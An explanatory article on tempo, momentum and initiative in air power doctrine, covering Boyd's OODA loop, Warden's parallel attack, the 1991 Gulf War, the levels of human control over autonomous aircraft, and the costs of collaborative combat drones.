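# Tempo and autonomy of unmanned aircraft operations in air power doctrine

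## What do tempo, momentum and initiative mean in air power doctrine?

Armed forces use the terms tempo, momentum and initiative for the advantage of acting sooner and more often than an opponent. Air forces rely on these terms heavily because aircraft travel faster than ships or ground vehicles, and because theorists, most famously John Boyd and John Warden, taught officers that the faster side tends to win. The terms have become more important with unmanned aircraft, which may choose some of their own actions. These aircraft could speed up an air campaign considerably, but they could also leave people less time to judge an attack before it happens.

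### What doctrine is and how far it binds

Most of the definitions come from military doctrine. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022) defines doctrine as the basic principles that armed forces follow when they act towards their objectives, and calls it authoritative but leaves its application to judgement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* (2022) defines it more plainly as "considered thought on the best way of doing things now". Policy, by contrast, prescribes and assigns tasks, while a concept proposes a solution where no adequate doctrine exists yet. When a British air manual states that weapons stay under human control, it is repeating government policy.

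The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, part of Britain's Ministry of Defence, leads the writing of doctrine that all the British services share. The US Air Force's counterpart is the LeMay Center. According to the *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026), the head of the US Air Force signs the two capstone publications and the center's commander signs the rest of the operational doctrine. NATO's member nations must approve its publications. Britain adopts NATO's text where it can and prints its own additions in marked boxes, which take precedence where terms or processes differ.

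NATO treats its high-level doctrine as part of a force's professional education and its tactical manuals as closer to instructions, so how strictly doctrine binds depends on its level. Nations can also record disagreements. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Land Operations* (2022) opens with reservations from Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United States. The text presented air attacks on ground targets as support for land operations, and one of France's objections was that air forces may also make such attacks as the main effort, with no friendly troops present. The United States told its personnel to follow American doctrine where the two conflict. Alliance definitions therefore provide a common vocabulary, but a member can still use the same word to mean something else.

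### Tempo

Tempo is the rate at which a force decides, acts and moves to its next action, relative to the opponent's rate. A force that attacks twice a day has a high tempo against an enemy who needs three days to recover from each attack, but a low tempo against one who recovers in an hour. The US Air Force makes the same comparison when it describes rapid, simultaneous attacks that can "overwhelm the enemy's capacity to adapt or recover".

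Tempo has three parts. Speed of decision covers the time between learning of an opportunity and giving an order, and speed of execution covers the time from the order to its effect. The third part is the speed of moving to the next action, which for aircraft includes flying home, refuelling, rearming and receiving a new task.

Tempo depends only partly on how fast aircraft fly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Air Power* (2022) states that speed allows aircraft to complete missions quickly, "generating tempo and offering the potential to exploit time". The US Marine Corps' *Being Faster* gives time equal weight: "We employ speed and use time to create tempo." In its example, a repair team that takes two days to return a damaged vehicle to action is slower, in its effect on the enemy, than one that does the job overnight, regardless of the vehicle's top speed.

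Suppose a headquarters needs 60 minutes to approve a strike, the aircraft spends 20 minutes in flight, and ground crews need 40 minutes to prepare it for the next task, so the whole cycle takes two hours. Halving the approval time would save 30 minutes, compared with 10 minutes from doubling the aircraft's speed.

The UK Ministry of Defence describes a case from October 2001, when the operators of an American unmanned aircraft found Mullah Muhammad Omar, the supreme leader of the Taliban, in a convoy of cars leaving Kabul. Neither the operators nor the commander of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain had the authority to approve a strike, so the request went to US Central Command in Tampa, Florida. Omar escaped during the wait. A faster aircraft would not have helped, because this one had already found him.

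NATO's command and control centre distinguishes speed from tempo differently. C2COE's *Speed of Relevance and Tempo in Multi-Domain Operations* (2026) assigns speed to the sensor and the shooter, and tempo to the operational and strategic levels, where commanders run campaigns and governments set their aims. The centre argues that what matters at the operational level is the quality and timing of assessments, and that compressing the decision itself "changes nothing". A quicker answer from Florida might have changed a great deal in the Omar case, but that is consistent with the centre's claim if approving a strike on one convoy was a tactical decision that had ended up with a distant headquarters. In that case, giving the authority to someone nearer the event is a better remedy than hurrying the headquarters.

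### Momentum and initiative

The term "momentum" comes from physics, where it means mass multiplied by velocity. In military use, it means the combined effect of a force's size and its speed in a chosen direction. Taken literally, the formula implies that a force could double its momentum by doubling either its numbers or its speed, which is why the idea appeals to air forces with few aircraft.

Soldiers also use "momentum" more loosely, for the way one success makes the next easier. An older edition of the US Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* uses it this way when it tells forces to "gain the initiative, build and maintain momentum, and exploit success" so as to control the tempo of operations. An army can have this kind of momentum without any change in its own size or speed, because its enemy is demoralised or short of fuel. An argument that starts from this loose sense and ends with the formula,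 which multiplies size by speed, therefore proves less than it seems to.

Initiative has two distinct senses. One concerns the enemy. NATO describes holding the initiative as "the ability to set or dictate the terms of action", which forces the opponent to keep responding and protecting itself. That posture is hard to recover from and usually ends in defeat. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a force might gain the initiative by trying to impose several dilemmas at the same time, through means that include momentum, tempo, deception, simultaneity, pre-emption and agility. Tempo is thus one of several means, and a slow force with a good deception plan can take the initiative from a quick one.

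In its other sense, initiative is a subordinate's freedom to act without new orders, guided by what the commander wants to achieve. It is central to mission command, in which commanders state the purpose and limits of a task and leave the method to subordinates. The US Air Force lists "disciplined initiative" among the six principles of mission command. British doctrine uses both senses in a sentence praising people who use initiative to act in original ways and who are determined to keep the initiative.

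Decision time connects the two. People who do not have to wait for orders can exploit an opening before it closes, so NATO makes subordinates' freedom of action a precondition for keeping the initiative over an enemy. But one can exist without the other. A large group of unmanned aircraft flying a fixed plan might put an enemy on the defensive even though no single aircraft in it has any initiative in the second sense.

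The manuals also differ on which of the three ideas comes first. In the American army's sequence, a force gains the initiative, builds momentum and so controls the tempo. In the British list, momentum and tempo are ways of gaining the initiative. Each probably strengthens the others, so it is difficult to say after a battle which one led to victory.

### How height, speed and reach produce tempo

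The UK Ministry of Defence bases its account of air power on three characteristics: height, speed and reach. Height lets aircraft observe and attack what is below them, and gives them a third dimension in which to evade threats. Speed lets them apply force quickly and shortens their exposure to enemy fire. They have reach because air covers the earth's whole surface, whereas water covers about 70 per cent of it, so aircraft can get to places that other forces cannot reach because of terrain.

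The manual links tempo to speed, but height and reach also contribute to it. Height helps a force find things earlier, so the commander can start deciding earlier. Speed shortens execution. Reach helps with the next action, because an aircraft can turn to a distant second target without anyone first moving a base.

Together the three produce further characteristics, which the ministry calls agility, ubiquity and concentration. Agility is the ability to switch between tasks, or even between theatres of war, sometimes within one mission. Ubiquity means that aircraft can pose or counter threats across a very wide area. Concentration means bringing force together at a chosen place and time, and precision weapons allow a few aircraft to do what once took many. Agility probably contributes most to tempo, because an aircraft that can switch tasks in flight does not have to return to base between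 them.

The same manual also counts the ability to fly slowly as an advantage, since it lets an aircraft stay longer over an area. A jet cruising at 900 kilometres an hour needs more than half an hour to reach a target 500 kilometres away, while a slow unmanned aircraft already circling above the target when the order comes needs no transit time. This is one reason unmanned aircraft can raise a force's tempo even though many of them are slower than crewed jets.

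Air power also has limits. Tankers can refuel aircraft in flight, but nobody has found a way to rearm them there, so they must eventually land. Aircraft carry less than ships or land vehicles, and their light structure means that minor damage can destroy them. Their influence may also fade unless they keep returning. The ministry responds to the payload limit by pointing to tempo, arguing that in a crisis a small load that arrives quickly may be worth far more than a large one that arrives much later.

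Air power is also "extremely sensitive to any misdirection" because of its speed and reach, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations*, a summary of NATO's current air doctrine. The document concludes that air power needs a fast decision cycle. Speed and reach raise tempo, but they also mean that a mistaken order has effects farther away and that there is less time to cancel it.

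### Command, control and what a machine may decide

UK Ministry of Defence doctrine defines command as the authority vested in an individual to direct, coordinate and control forces. Control is the work done under that authority, such as assigning aircraft, keeping them out of one another's way and changing the plan as events unfold.

The US Air Force separates command from control in its formula of centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. One commander keeps responsibility for the operation but delegates planning, coordination and assessment to several places, partly so that the force can hold the initiative when an enemy contests its operations. In their air doctrine, Britain and NATO prefer centralised control with decentralised execution, which keeps more of that work in one headquarters. Software can already take on parts of control, such as routing and timing,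 but on the British definition it cannot hold command.

How much of the work a system can take on depends partly on whether it is automated or autonomous. In NATO's agreed definitions, which the UK Ministry of Defence reproduces, an automated system "follows a predetermined set of rules to provide a predictable outcome". An autonomous system decides and acts towards a goal within set limits, using what it knows and its changing picture of the situation, and its course of action may be "optimal but potentially unpredictable". An aircraft is automated if it flies a stored route and turns for home by rule when it loses its radio link. It is autonomous if it is given an area to search and works out its own way round an unexpected radar.

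An automated system can carry out very complicated tasks, so complexity does not distinguish it from an autonomous one. Unpredictability is not a fault in an autonomous system, because a machine whose every move its designers could foresee would be useful only in situations they had also foreseen. Even officials can easily confuse the terms. One page after printing the definitions, the ministry argues that commanders are unlikely to want weapons with no human involvement because of the "inherent unpredictability" of a "fully automated" system, but NATO defines automated systems as predictable.

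A separate set of terms describes the position of the person. US Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1, *Artificial Intelligence*, of April 2025 records three arrangements without endorsing any of them:

- With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each action.
- With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action.
- With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve nor veto it.

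These terms do not correspond exactly to the NATO definitions. An autonomous aircraft may plan its whole attack and then wait for permission to fire, while a simple automated gun may fire at anything that crosses a beam, with nobody able to stop it. One aircraft can also combine all three arrangements if it steers without supervision, lets an operator veto its search pattern and needs approval before it releases a weapon. Saying that a person is "in the loop" is therefore of little use without specifying which action the person approves.

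The arrangements differ in how much delay they add. With a human in the loop, every attack includes the time that person takes to think. With a human on the loop, there is no added delay unless the person intervenes, but they can veto an attack only if there is enough time between the machine's choice and its action. With the human out of the loop, both the human delay and the human judgement at that point are removed.

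Air forces want both speed and human judgement. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for a fast decision cycle and, in the same manual, gives an absolute guarantee that British weapons will always be under human control. Part of its answer is to move the judgement earlier, by allowing a weapon to run in an automatic mode if a person has set its parameters. That helps only as far as the person could foresee what the weapon would encounter. The ministry presents the wait for approval in the Omar case as an example of lost tempo, but it also accepts that a senior commander may need to keep the decision when the stakes are high enough. A force that sets out to raise its tempo has to distinguish waiting that can be cut without loss from time that someone is using to decide whether the attack should happen at all.

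## Why do air power theorists think the faster side wins?

Air power theorists have different reasons for thinking the faster side wins. The first theorists thought whoever struck first would win, because they believed nobody could stop a bomber. John Boyd argued that a side that keeps changing the situation leaves its opponent reacting to events that are already over. John Warden argued that an attacker who hits enough targets at once gives the enemy no time to repair them. These claims need different evidence, and some have much more of it than others.

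### Striking first

The earliest claim comes from Giulio Douhet's *The Command of the Air* (1921). Douhet was an Italian artillery officer who had commanded his army's aviation section. During the First World War he proposed using 500 bombers to break the stalemate with Austria. He criticised his superiors so sharply in the proposal that the army court-martialled him.

*Air Power and Warfare* (Tami Davis Biddle, US Army War College, 2019) describes Douhet's reasoning. Douhet thought that nothing on the ground could interfere with an aircraft in flight, and that anti-aircraft guns would bring one down about as often as a musket hits a swallow. He expected little more from defending fighters. On this view, a country can protect itself only by destroying enemy bombers on the ground, and if it waits, it risks losing its own air force first. The side that strikes first successfully gains what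 Douhet called command of the air, and can then bomb the enemy's cities with explosives, incendiaries and gas until the enemy government asks for terms.

Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) after the war, also wanted to attack at once, but his reason was to seize the initiative from the enemy. In a 1928 memorandum he proposed to "paralyse from the very outset" the enemy's munitions production. He expected both sides to get some bombers through. The people who suffered the heavier bombing would then demand protection, their government would move aircraft from attack to defence, and the other side could bomb even harder.

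Trenchard had some evidence for the first step, because British civilians did call for better air defences after German raids. But Biddle finds that they were indignant rather than terrified and wanted retaliation, so they were not about to make their government surrender. She concludes from a century of bombing that civilians and war economies usually hold up better than air theorists expect. Douhet was also wrong about defence, since Britain kept control of its airspace in 1940 and stayed in the war. Once defenders can shoot down enough bombers to survive the opening attack, much depends on how quickly each side can act again.

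Later theorists therefore looked for an advantage in time that would last beyond the first day. Phillip Meilinger, an American air force officer and historian, wrote in *Ten Propositions Regarding Air Power* (1995) that air power shocks an enemy by "dominating the fourth dimension", meaning time. Aircraft can arrive before the defender is ready and return before the defender has recovered. Meilinger drew on Boyd and thought Boyd's whole theory rested on the "enormous psychological strain" that an enemy suffers when decisions and movements come too quickly. Brown and Osinga (2025), in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, quote that summary as typical of how people read Boyd, and consider it too narrow.

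### Boyd's argument, from the cockpit to the loop

Boyd flew fighters in the Korean War and later helped shape the F-15 and F-16. After retiring from the US Air Force in 1975, he spent two decades reading military history and science, and presented what he found in briefings, some lasting hours. He published almost nothing, so his argument survives mainly in the slides collected as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* and in recordings that Ian Brown, a US Marine Corps officer, has transcribed.

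The idea grew out of a wrong prediction about fighter aircraft. Boyd had worked out a mathematical way to compare fighters by how well they could gain and lose energy, and it predicted a close contest between the prototype of the F-16 and its rival. The F-16 won easily. According to Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore who wrote his doctorate on Boyd, Boyd traced the difference to how quickly the aircraft could switch from one manoeuvre to another. Boyd called such a switch a fast transient. For example, a pilot with an enemy behind him can brake into a hard turn. The pursuer loses because he is still flying towards where his target was going a moment ago, so he overshoots and ends up in front. A higher top speed would not help the pilot being chased to do this.

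In "Patterns of Conflict", his longest briefing, Boyd turned this into a rule for war in general. A force should work at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, now called the OODA loop. His reason was that such a force looks ambiguous to its enemy, who cannot form an accurate picture of events, an advantage that has little to do with arriving first.

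Boyd drew the loop only in 1995, in a short set of slides called "The Essence of Winning and Losing". His drawing has four steps:

- Observation takes in unfolding circumstances, information from outside and the results of one's own earlier actions.
- Orientation is the work of making sense of it all. Boyd lists what goes into it: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experience, new information, and the habit of taking ideas apart and recombining them.
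- Decision is the choice of a response, which Boyd labels a hypothesis, because nobody can be sure that it will work.
- Action is the test of that hypothesis, and its results return as new observations.

The drawing also has arrows that skip steps. Orientation guides action directly, so a trained pilot can break away from a missile without stopping to choose. It guides observation too, because people look for what they expect to find.

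That second arrow is the main reason Boyd cared more about orientation than about the other three steps. In December 1941, for example, American radar operators detected the Japanese aircraft most of an hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor and reported them promptly. The officer who took the call believed they were American bombers due that morning and told the operators not to worry. Faster detection or reporting would only have led him to the same mistake sooner.

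### How mismatches lead to collapse

Boyd wanted an attacker to repeatedly create mismatches between what the enemy observes or imagines and what it must react to in order to survive. Suppose an attacker shifts its main effort every two hours, while the defender needs three hours to turn a report into a response. The defender responds to a noon report at three o'clock, but the attacker already moved at two. The defender starts again from a fresh report and responds at six, after the attacker has moved again. Every response is late, but on these figures alone the delay never grows, and an army can survive for a long time while responding late.

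Boyd argued that lateness leads to collapse because of how mismatches affect people. A commander whose responses keep failing begins to overreact to some reports and ignore others. Subordinates receive orders that do not fit what they can see, so they trust headquarters less. Boyd named menace, uncertainty and mistrust as the pressures that break the bonds within a force. Once these bonds break, units fight separately, and the attacker can isolate and defeat them one at a time. Osinga adds that errors compound, so an attacker may need only a small lead at the start, provided the enemy gets no chance to correct its errors.

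The argument therefore depends on the defender failing to notice that its picture of events is wrong. A slower headquarters can still break the sequence if it realises this early, stops sending units after old reports and reassesses what the enemy is doing. Boyd's remedies for menace, uncertainty and mistrust were initiative, adaptability and what he called harmony. He also wanted commanders to decentralise tactical decisions so that the people nearest to an event could correct a false picture themselves.

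### Cycling faster or adapting better

Most officers learn the OODA loop as a circle of four boxes, which Boyd never drew, along with the advice to go round it faster than the enemy. That version quickly reached official policy. In their 1996 statement of long-term defence plans, *Joint Vision 2010*, the American chiefs of staff promised that US forces would achieve "OODA-loop dominance" by observing, orienting, deciding and acting much faster than their opponents. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq in 2003, also spoke of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle.

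Osinga thinks this mistakes one of Boyd's methods for his aim. Boyd's stated strategic aim was to reduce the enemy's capacity to adapt while improving one's own. Speed helps with that, especially in tactical fighting. But speed was only part of Boyd's advice to tacticians, which was to go through the loop "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity". An enemy can learn the rhythm of a force that always attacks at the same high rate, so Boyd also wanted commanders to vary their tempo and sometimes slow down.

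Speed also matters less in larger conflicts. A pilot has seconds to recover from a surprise, but a state that loses a battle can still change its doctrine, build different weapons or find allies. Osinga notes that Boyd's advice at the state level is largely about steps such as isolating the enemy and attracting uncommitted countries. Boyd also expected small units to run quick cycles within a slower, broader pattern set by their commanders.

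The two readings would lead an air force to spend its money differently. An air force that wants to cycle faster buys data links, sensors and computers, while one that wants to adapt better puts people of different backgrounds in its headquarters and gives them unfamiliar problems, so that they learn to drop a wrong idea. Osinga recommends this variety because Boyd wanted a repertoire of orientations, which a single shared doctrine cannot provide. He accepts that a force also needs enough of a common outlook to stop its units from surprising one another.

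Boyd's full set of briefings supports Osinga's reading better, but the popular reading is partly based on Boyd's own advice, since he often recommended going faster. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an article on a website devoted to his ideas, he still described the loop as a plain sequence of four steps in 1989 and worked out the more elaborate version only in the early 1990s. An officer who heard him lecture in the 1980s could therefore have learned the simple version from Boyd himself.

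### Warden, Deptula and parallel attack

Boyd's slides deal almost entirely with land warfare. Warden, another US Air Force colonel, said more about what aircraft should attack. He described an enemy state as a system of five concentric rings, with leaders at the centre. The other rings, moving outward, are essentials such as electricity and oil, infrastructure such as roads and railways, the population, and the armed forces. He gave most weight to the leaders because only they can decide to give in. He did not recommend bombing the population directly.

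An army normally has to fight through the outer ring before it can threaten the inner ones, while aircraft can attack several rings on the same night. Warden called this parallel attack and contrasted it with serial attack, in which a force attacks one target or group of targets before moving to the next.

A higher tempo gives an attacker an advantage because repairs take time. If a country has 30 power stations and each takes ten days to repair, an attacker who disables one a day will never have more than ten out of action at once, because engineers restore the first as the eleventh fails. An attacker who disables all 30 in one night may drop no more bombs than the first drops in a month, but leaves the whole country without power and forces the repair teams to choose where to begin.

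In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Warden's staff in Washington drew up a plan of this kind called Instant Thunder, with 84 targets for six days of bombing. Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula worked on it and became one of the main planners of the larger campaign that followed. The plan for the first 24 hours of that campaign, in 1991, contained about 150 targets. *Effects-Based Operations* (2001), Deptula's later account of the theory, reports that this was more than the US Eighth Air Force, the main American bomber force in Britain, had hit in all of 1942 and 1943.

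Deptula attributed the difference partly to guided bombs and to stealth aircraft that could reach defended targets without a big escort. He also changed the aim of each attack. An air defence headquarters only has to stop working for as long as the attackers need, even if the building survives, so planners could assign fewer bombs to each site and use the rest elsewhere.

The comparison with 1943 needs some care because the targets may differ in size. A target for the Eighth Air Force might be a large factory complex, while a target in 1991 might be a single building or a telephone exchange. Target counts also measure the attacker's actions, not their effect on the enemy.

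### How the 1991 war tests the theory

Robert Pape, an American political scientist, took up that question in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He sorted coercive bombing into four strategies, which Biddle summarises. Punishment means inflicting pain on a society. Risk means sparing some valuable targets while threatening to hit them later. Denial means damaging the enemy's armed forces until they can no longer give it security. Decapitation means striking leaders and their communications. Warden's theory is largely one of decapitation because it emphasises the inner ring, and Pape argued that decapitation seldom works. Leaders are hard to find, their successors may continue the war, and governments usually have more than one way to send an order.

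Events in Iraq support Pape on most of these points. The bombing did not kill Saddam Hussein or bring about a coup. Twelve days after it began, Iraqi troops attacked the Saudi town of Khafji. Iraqi crews kept firing Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and in late February the government in Baghdad could still order its army out of Kuwait. A paralysed state could not have done these things. Pape credited denial, meaning the weeks of attacks on the Iraqi army that persuaded Saddam he could not hold Kuwait.

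Defenders of parallel attack can point to a narrower success against Iraq's air defence network. On the first night the coalition struck radars, command posts and communications across the network, which never worked properly as a whole again. Many guns and missiles survived, but their crews had to fight without a shared picture of the airspace, and coalition aircraft flew over most of the country with light losses. The coalition did damage faster than the Iraqis could repair it or adapt, much as Warden had predicted.

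Parallel attack seems to work best against systems like Iraq's air defence network, which had a limited number of important sites and a single job that it had to do within minutes. A government can fall back on couriers, local commanders and orders issued before the war, and it can often wait a day for an answer. Iraq's radar network collapsed in 1991, but the war does not support the much larger claim that parallel attack can make a state collapse.

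Pape also insisted that air superiority comes before all four of his strategies, because bombers cannot work through a target list while strong defences are shooting at them. The coalition won it very early in the 1991 war. By contrast, the RAF's *The Air Operating Concept* (2023) attributes the "static, attritional warfare" in Ukraine to both sides' failure to gain meaningful control of the air. Without that control, a force may have no safe way to carry out a simultaneous attack, even if its plans are good.

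### Can anyone measure the loop?

Boyd's theory is harder to test than Warden's, because nobody has settled what to count. Osinga reviews the main objections. Jim Storr, a British army officer, argued that people in real headquarters observe, interpret and act continuously rather than in loops, with many decisions proceeding at once at different levels. James Hasik criticized Boyd for applying ideas from thermodynamics and quantum physics by analogy to human affairs, where they may not apply. Thomas Hughes, in his article "The Cult of the Quick", objected to the stress on speed, which may matter little in a long war or an insurgency.

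Osinga answers Storr by pointing out that Boyd did describe many loops, nested inside one another and running at different speeds. That is a fair account of what Boyd taught, but it makes the loops harder to measure. If every squadron, headquarters and ministry has its own loop with overlapping steps, there is no obvious moment to start or stop a clock. An observer can time particular tasks, such as the approval of a strike, but the sum of these times does not measure the loop Boyd drew, because most of orientation consists of habits and beliefs that people acquired years earlier.

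*Speed versus Quickness*, an article defending Boyd, describes two sides, A and B. B goes through its loops faster, but A understands B's thinking better and so controls the pace of events. The article concludes that A had the "quicker" loop, even though B's were "inherently faster". This fits Boyd's emphasis on orientation, but it also means that nobody can tell which side is quicker until one of them has gained the advantage, and a theory used in this way can explain any result. The historian Michael Hankins similarly complains in *Flying Camelot* (2021) that the loop is vague enough for supporters and critics alike to see what they want in it.

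The victories Boyd cited do not settle whether the faster side wins, either. At the start of "Patterns of Conflict", he lists the German defeat of France in 1940, the success of American F-86 fighters against MiG-15s in Korea, and an Israeli raid in 1976, evidently the rescue of hostages at Entebbe in Uganda. Boyd also credited the American success in Korea to the pilots' training and the clear view from their cockpits. In 1940 the French command was slow, but it had also sent many of its best troops into Belgium while the main German attack came through the Ardennes. A faster headquarters with the same expectations might have sent them to Belgium sooner. Entebbe was a single surprise attack, so there were hardly any repeated decision cycles in which one side could outpace the other.

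Osinga concedes that Boyd chose his historical examples selectively, relied on secondary sources and never tested the loop as a hypothesis. In response to the charge that Boyd considered only confirming cases, he notes that Boyd's briefings also cover defences against blitzkrieg and guerrilla warfare, including occasions when the supposedly superior method failed. He regards Boyd's work as a partial theory, strongest on the conduct of campaigns.

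A force plausibly suffers when events move faster than it can understand them, and there are many cases in which one did. The evidence is much weaker that cutting a given number of minutes from a decision cycle brings a given advantage, or that the side with the shorter cycle usually wins. The difference matters when an air force decides how much to spend on speed, or how much human checking to give up for it.

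### Decision superiority, and software inside the loop

The theory is nevertheless well established in official thinking. The RAF bases its concept on two advantages, the first of which is "decision superiority", defined as making better and quicker decisions than its adversaries. It describes a cycle in which the force senses what is happening, understands it, decides, acts and learns from the results. The RAF aims to complete this cycle faster than the enemy and with better information, while disrupting the enemy's decisions.

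The concept reflects both readings of Boyd. The demand to finish the cycle sooner comes from the popular version, and the learning step is closer to Osinga's. The RAF also tells its people to expect attacks on their headquarters and communications, and to train to operate without them. It relies on mission command to keep a scattered force working when orders do not arrive. The concept has no rule for choosing between a better decision and a quicker one when a commander cannot have both, such as when an extra satellite pass may improve a decision but delay it by an hour.

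American writers have looked for uses of Boyd's ideas beyond speed. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* (Price, 2023) takes a list of degrees of collapse from Boyd's 1987 briefing and applies it to joint all-domain operations, the American term for combining forces in the air, on land, at sea, in space and in cyberspace. The list could help planners who want to disorganise an enemy without having to annihilate it, and it would give them something to look for besides the speed of their own staff.

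The RAF expects artificial intelligence to help with nearly every part of the cycle. It wants software to pick out the most relevant information from large amounts of data, develop and refine options for commanders, write orders assigning aircraft to tasks, and revise plans as events change. It also suggests that software could defend automatically against swarms of unmanned aircraft. The commander still chooses among the options, at least in the part of the concept on decisions.

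In Boyd's terms, software that selects reports or proposes options does part of the orienting as well as the observing, even when a person makes the final decision. Selecting the most relevant reports requires some idea of what is relevant, and offering three options means leaving out all the others. If the program drops the one report that contradicts the general picture, the commander will decide quickly and confidently based on a picture that doesn't match reality.

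Scholars who have studied this point mostly expect human judgement to become more important. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue that machine learning makes predictions easier to produce, which makes good data and clear judgement about what the predictions are for more valuable. Both are often scarce in war, and an enemy has every reason to corrupt the data and confuse the judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect more friction and controversy inside armed forces that adopt these systems, and doubt that adoption will lead to rapid robotic war.

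James Johnson reaches a related conclusion in *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2022). He argues that software cannot reliably replace people in understanding a strategic situation, and that limiting it to tactical tasks will not contain its effects, because fast tactical actions can have strategic consequences. His first claim has held up less well than his second, since AI systems have become far more capable at reasoning about unfamiliar problems. But a system that reasons well can still rely on planted data or pursue the wrong purpose, and a faster cycle leaves people less time to notice.

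Boyd's call for a variety of orientations also applies to software. Officers with different training may disagree about an ambiguous radar track, and the disagreement can expose a mistake. If every headquarters relies on the same model, they may all read the track the same way. An enemy who learned to mislead that model could create the same false picture at every headquarters at once, and the system's speed would help spread it.

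## Can speed make up for a smaller force?

A small air force can partly make up for having fewer aircraft by flying each one more often, until its aircraft, crews or bases reach their limits. *Military Momentum*, a 2013 article by Air Commodore Paddy Teakle in the RAF's journal *Air Power Review*, examines how far this can go. European governments were then cutting their forces after the financial crisis. Latvia had cut its defence budget by 21 per cent in 2009, and Teakle expected Britain and Germany to cut theirs by about 8 per cent between 2011 and 2015.

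### Teakle's argument

Teakle applied the physics formula for momentum, mass times velocity, literally to military forces, so a force that loses half its mass can in principle keep its momentum by doubling its velocity. A stationary force has no momentum, however large it is. This worried Teakle because British units were about to return from Afghanistan and wait at their bases for the next crisis, when they would have to get moving quickly.

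Momentum depends on direction as well as speed. Two objects of equal mass moving at the same speed in opposite directions have a combined momentum of zero. Similarly, an air force can operate at a high tempo and achieve little if its units are working towards different ends. Teakle quoted Chekhov's remark that a monk and a revolutionary who both hear the cry "Forward" will go in opposite directions. The commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, gives an air force its direction.

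Teakle also set a lower limit, which he called critical mass, below which no increase in velocity can compensate for the missing forces. This minimum includes transport, supply, training and education as well as combat units, so a government cannot safely keep all its fighters and cut everything that supports them. Teakle gave no figure for Britain because the minimum depends on what the government wants its forces to do. He foresaw that budget officials might use his argument to justify cuts, and warned them that velocity depends on many variables and that a small force may be unable to move fast enough when it needs to.

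Teakle described tempo as the ability to operate "at the speed of the problem", which depends on how complicated the problem is, so he didn't think faster was always better. If an enemy moves its missile launchers every six hours, a force that can find and attack them within five is fast enough. If the force's staff can't yet tell launchers from ordinary lorries, attacking more vehicles a day only wastes weapons. Teakle expected commanders to need patience at the start of a campaign, when they may know that something is happening but not why. Sometimes they should give up time or ground to let an opening appear, as long as they can exploit it quickly. They can also gain relative speed by slowing the enemy down.

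### How far ten aircraft can replace twenty

For example, if an air force has 20 aircraft and each flies two sorties (individual flights) a day, it flies 40 sorties a day. If the government scraps half the fleet, each of the ten remaining aircraft must fly four sorties a day to match that total. But if a sortie and the preparation for the next one take eight hours together, each aircraft can fly only three times a day, and the smaller force flies 30 sorties. To reach 40, it would have to cut the cycle to six hours.

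At three sorties each, the force needs at least 14 aircraft to fly 40 sorties, so 14 is its critical mass for this task. Buying four more fighters or adding ten cheap unmanned aircraft that each fly once a day would make up the shortfall.

### Affordable mass

American officials call the second solution "affordable mass". According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), the US Air Force's fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because aircraft cost so much to develop, buy and operate. The service wants to fly unmanned jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), alongside its crewed fighters. They are supposed to cost about a third as much as those fighters, so the service could buy more of them and perhaps overwhelm an enemy's air defences.

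The U.S. Air Force has changed its planned number of collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) several times. In 2023 an official described a notional fleet of 1,000, two for each of about 500 advanced crewed fighters. The first firm goal was just over 100 by 2029. In April 2026 the service told Congress that it would buy more than 150 before fiscal year 2031, Army Recognition reported. In June it awarded production contracts for General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44 (D'Urso, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, 2026). By September the goal had grown to at least 500 in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

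The Air Force has estimated the price of each CCA at about $30 million, and officials say they are paying less than that. It requested $996.5 million to start buying them in 2027. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* estimates that this would buy around 40 aircraft if the price fell below $25 million. To reach 500 by 2032, the Air Force would then have to add about 90 a year for five years. At $25 million each, that is about $2.3 billion a year, more than double the 2027 request. Production capacity may be less of an obstacle than funding, since Aerospace America reports that a new production line can build 150 CCA a year.

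A second programme, the Massed Modular Aircraft (MMA), is meant to replace the MQ-9 Reaper, a slow, armed aircraft that American crews fly remotely. The Air Force plans to have 100 by 2029 and 500 by 2032. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, DIU usher MMA competition along with 7 new awards* (2026) gives a planned price of $10 million each, against $30 million to $50 million for a Reaper. The Air Force also wants nearly 28,000 cheap cruise missiles over five years. These can be used only once, but they are also meant to give an enemy more to shoot at than it can handle.

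Some critics doubt that CCA are still cheap enough. Asia Times reports their complaint that the target price rose from $3 million to between $25 million and $30 million because the Air Force kept adding expensive features. The two prices may not describe similar aircraft, though. For an earlier generation of designs, the Mitchell Institute (2020), an American air power think tank, estimated that a small jet with minimal equipment might cost $2 million to $3 million. It put fully equipped aircraft at $10 million to $15 million, and the most capable at $20 million or more. Much of the gap is therefore the price of sensors and other equipment. Critics object to this added expense, but the aircraft could do much less without the equipment. The Air Force may partly agree with the critics. Tirpak (2025) reported in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus* that its secretary, Troy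 Meink, was leaning towards a cheaper and less sophisticated second batch.

These prices make it possible to cost the earlier example. If a CCA costs $30 million and a fighter three times as much, the options look like this:

| Force | Sorties a day | Purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fighters flying twice a day | 40 | $1.8 billion |
| 10 fighters flying three times a day | 30 | $0.9 billion |
| 14 fighters flying three times a day | 42 | $1.26 billion |
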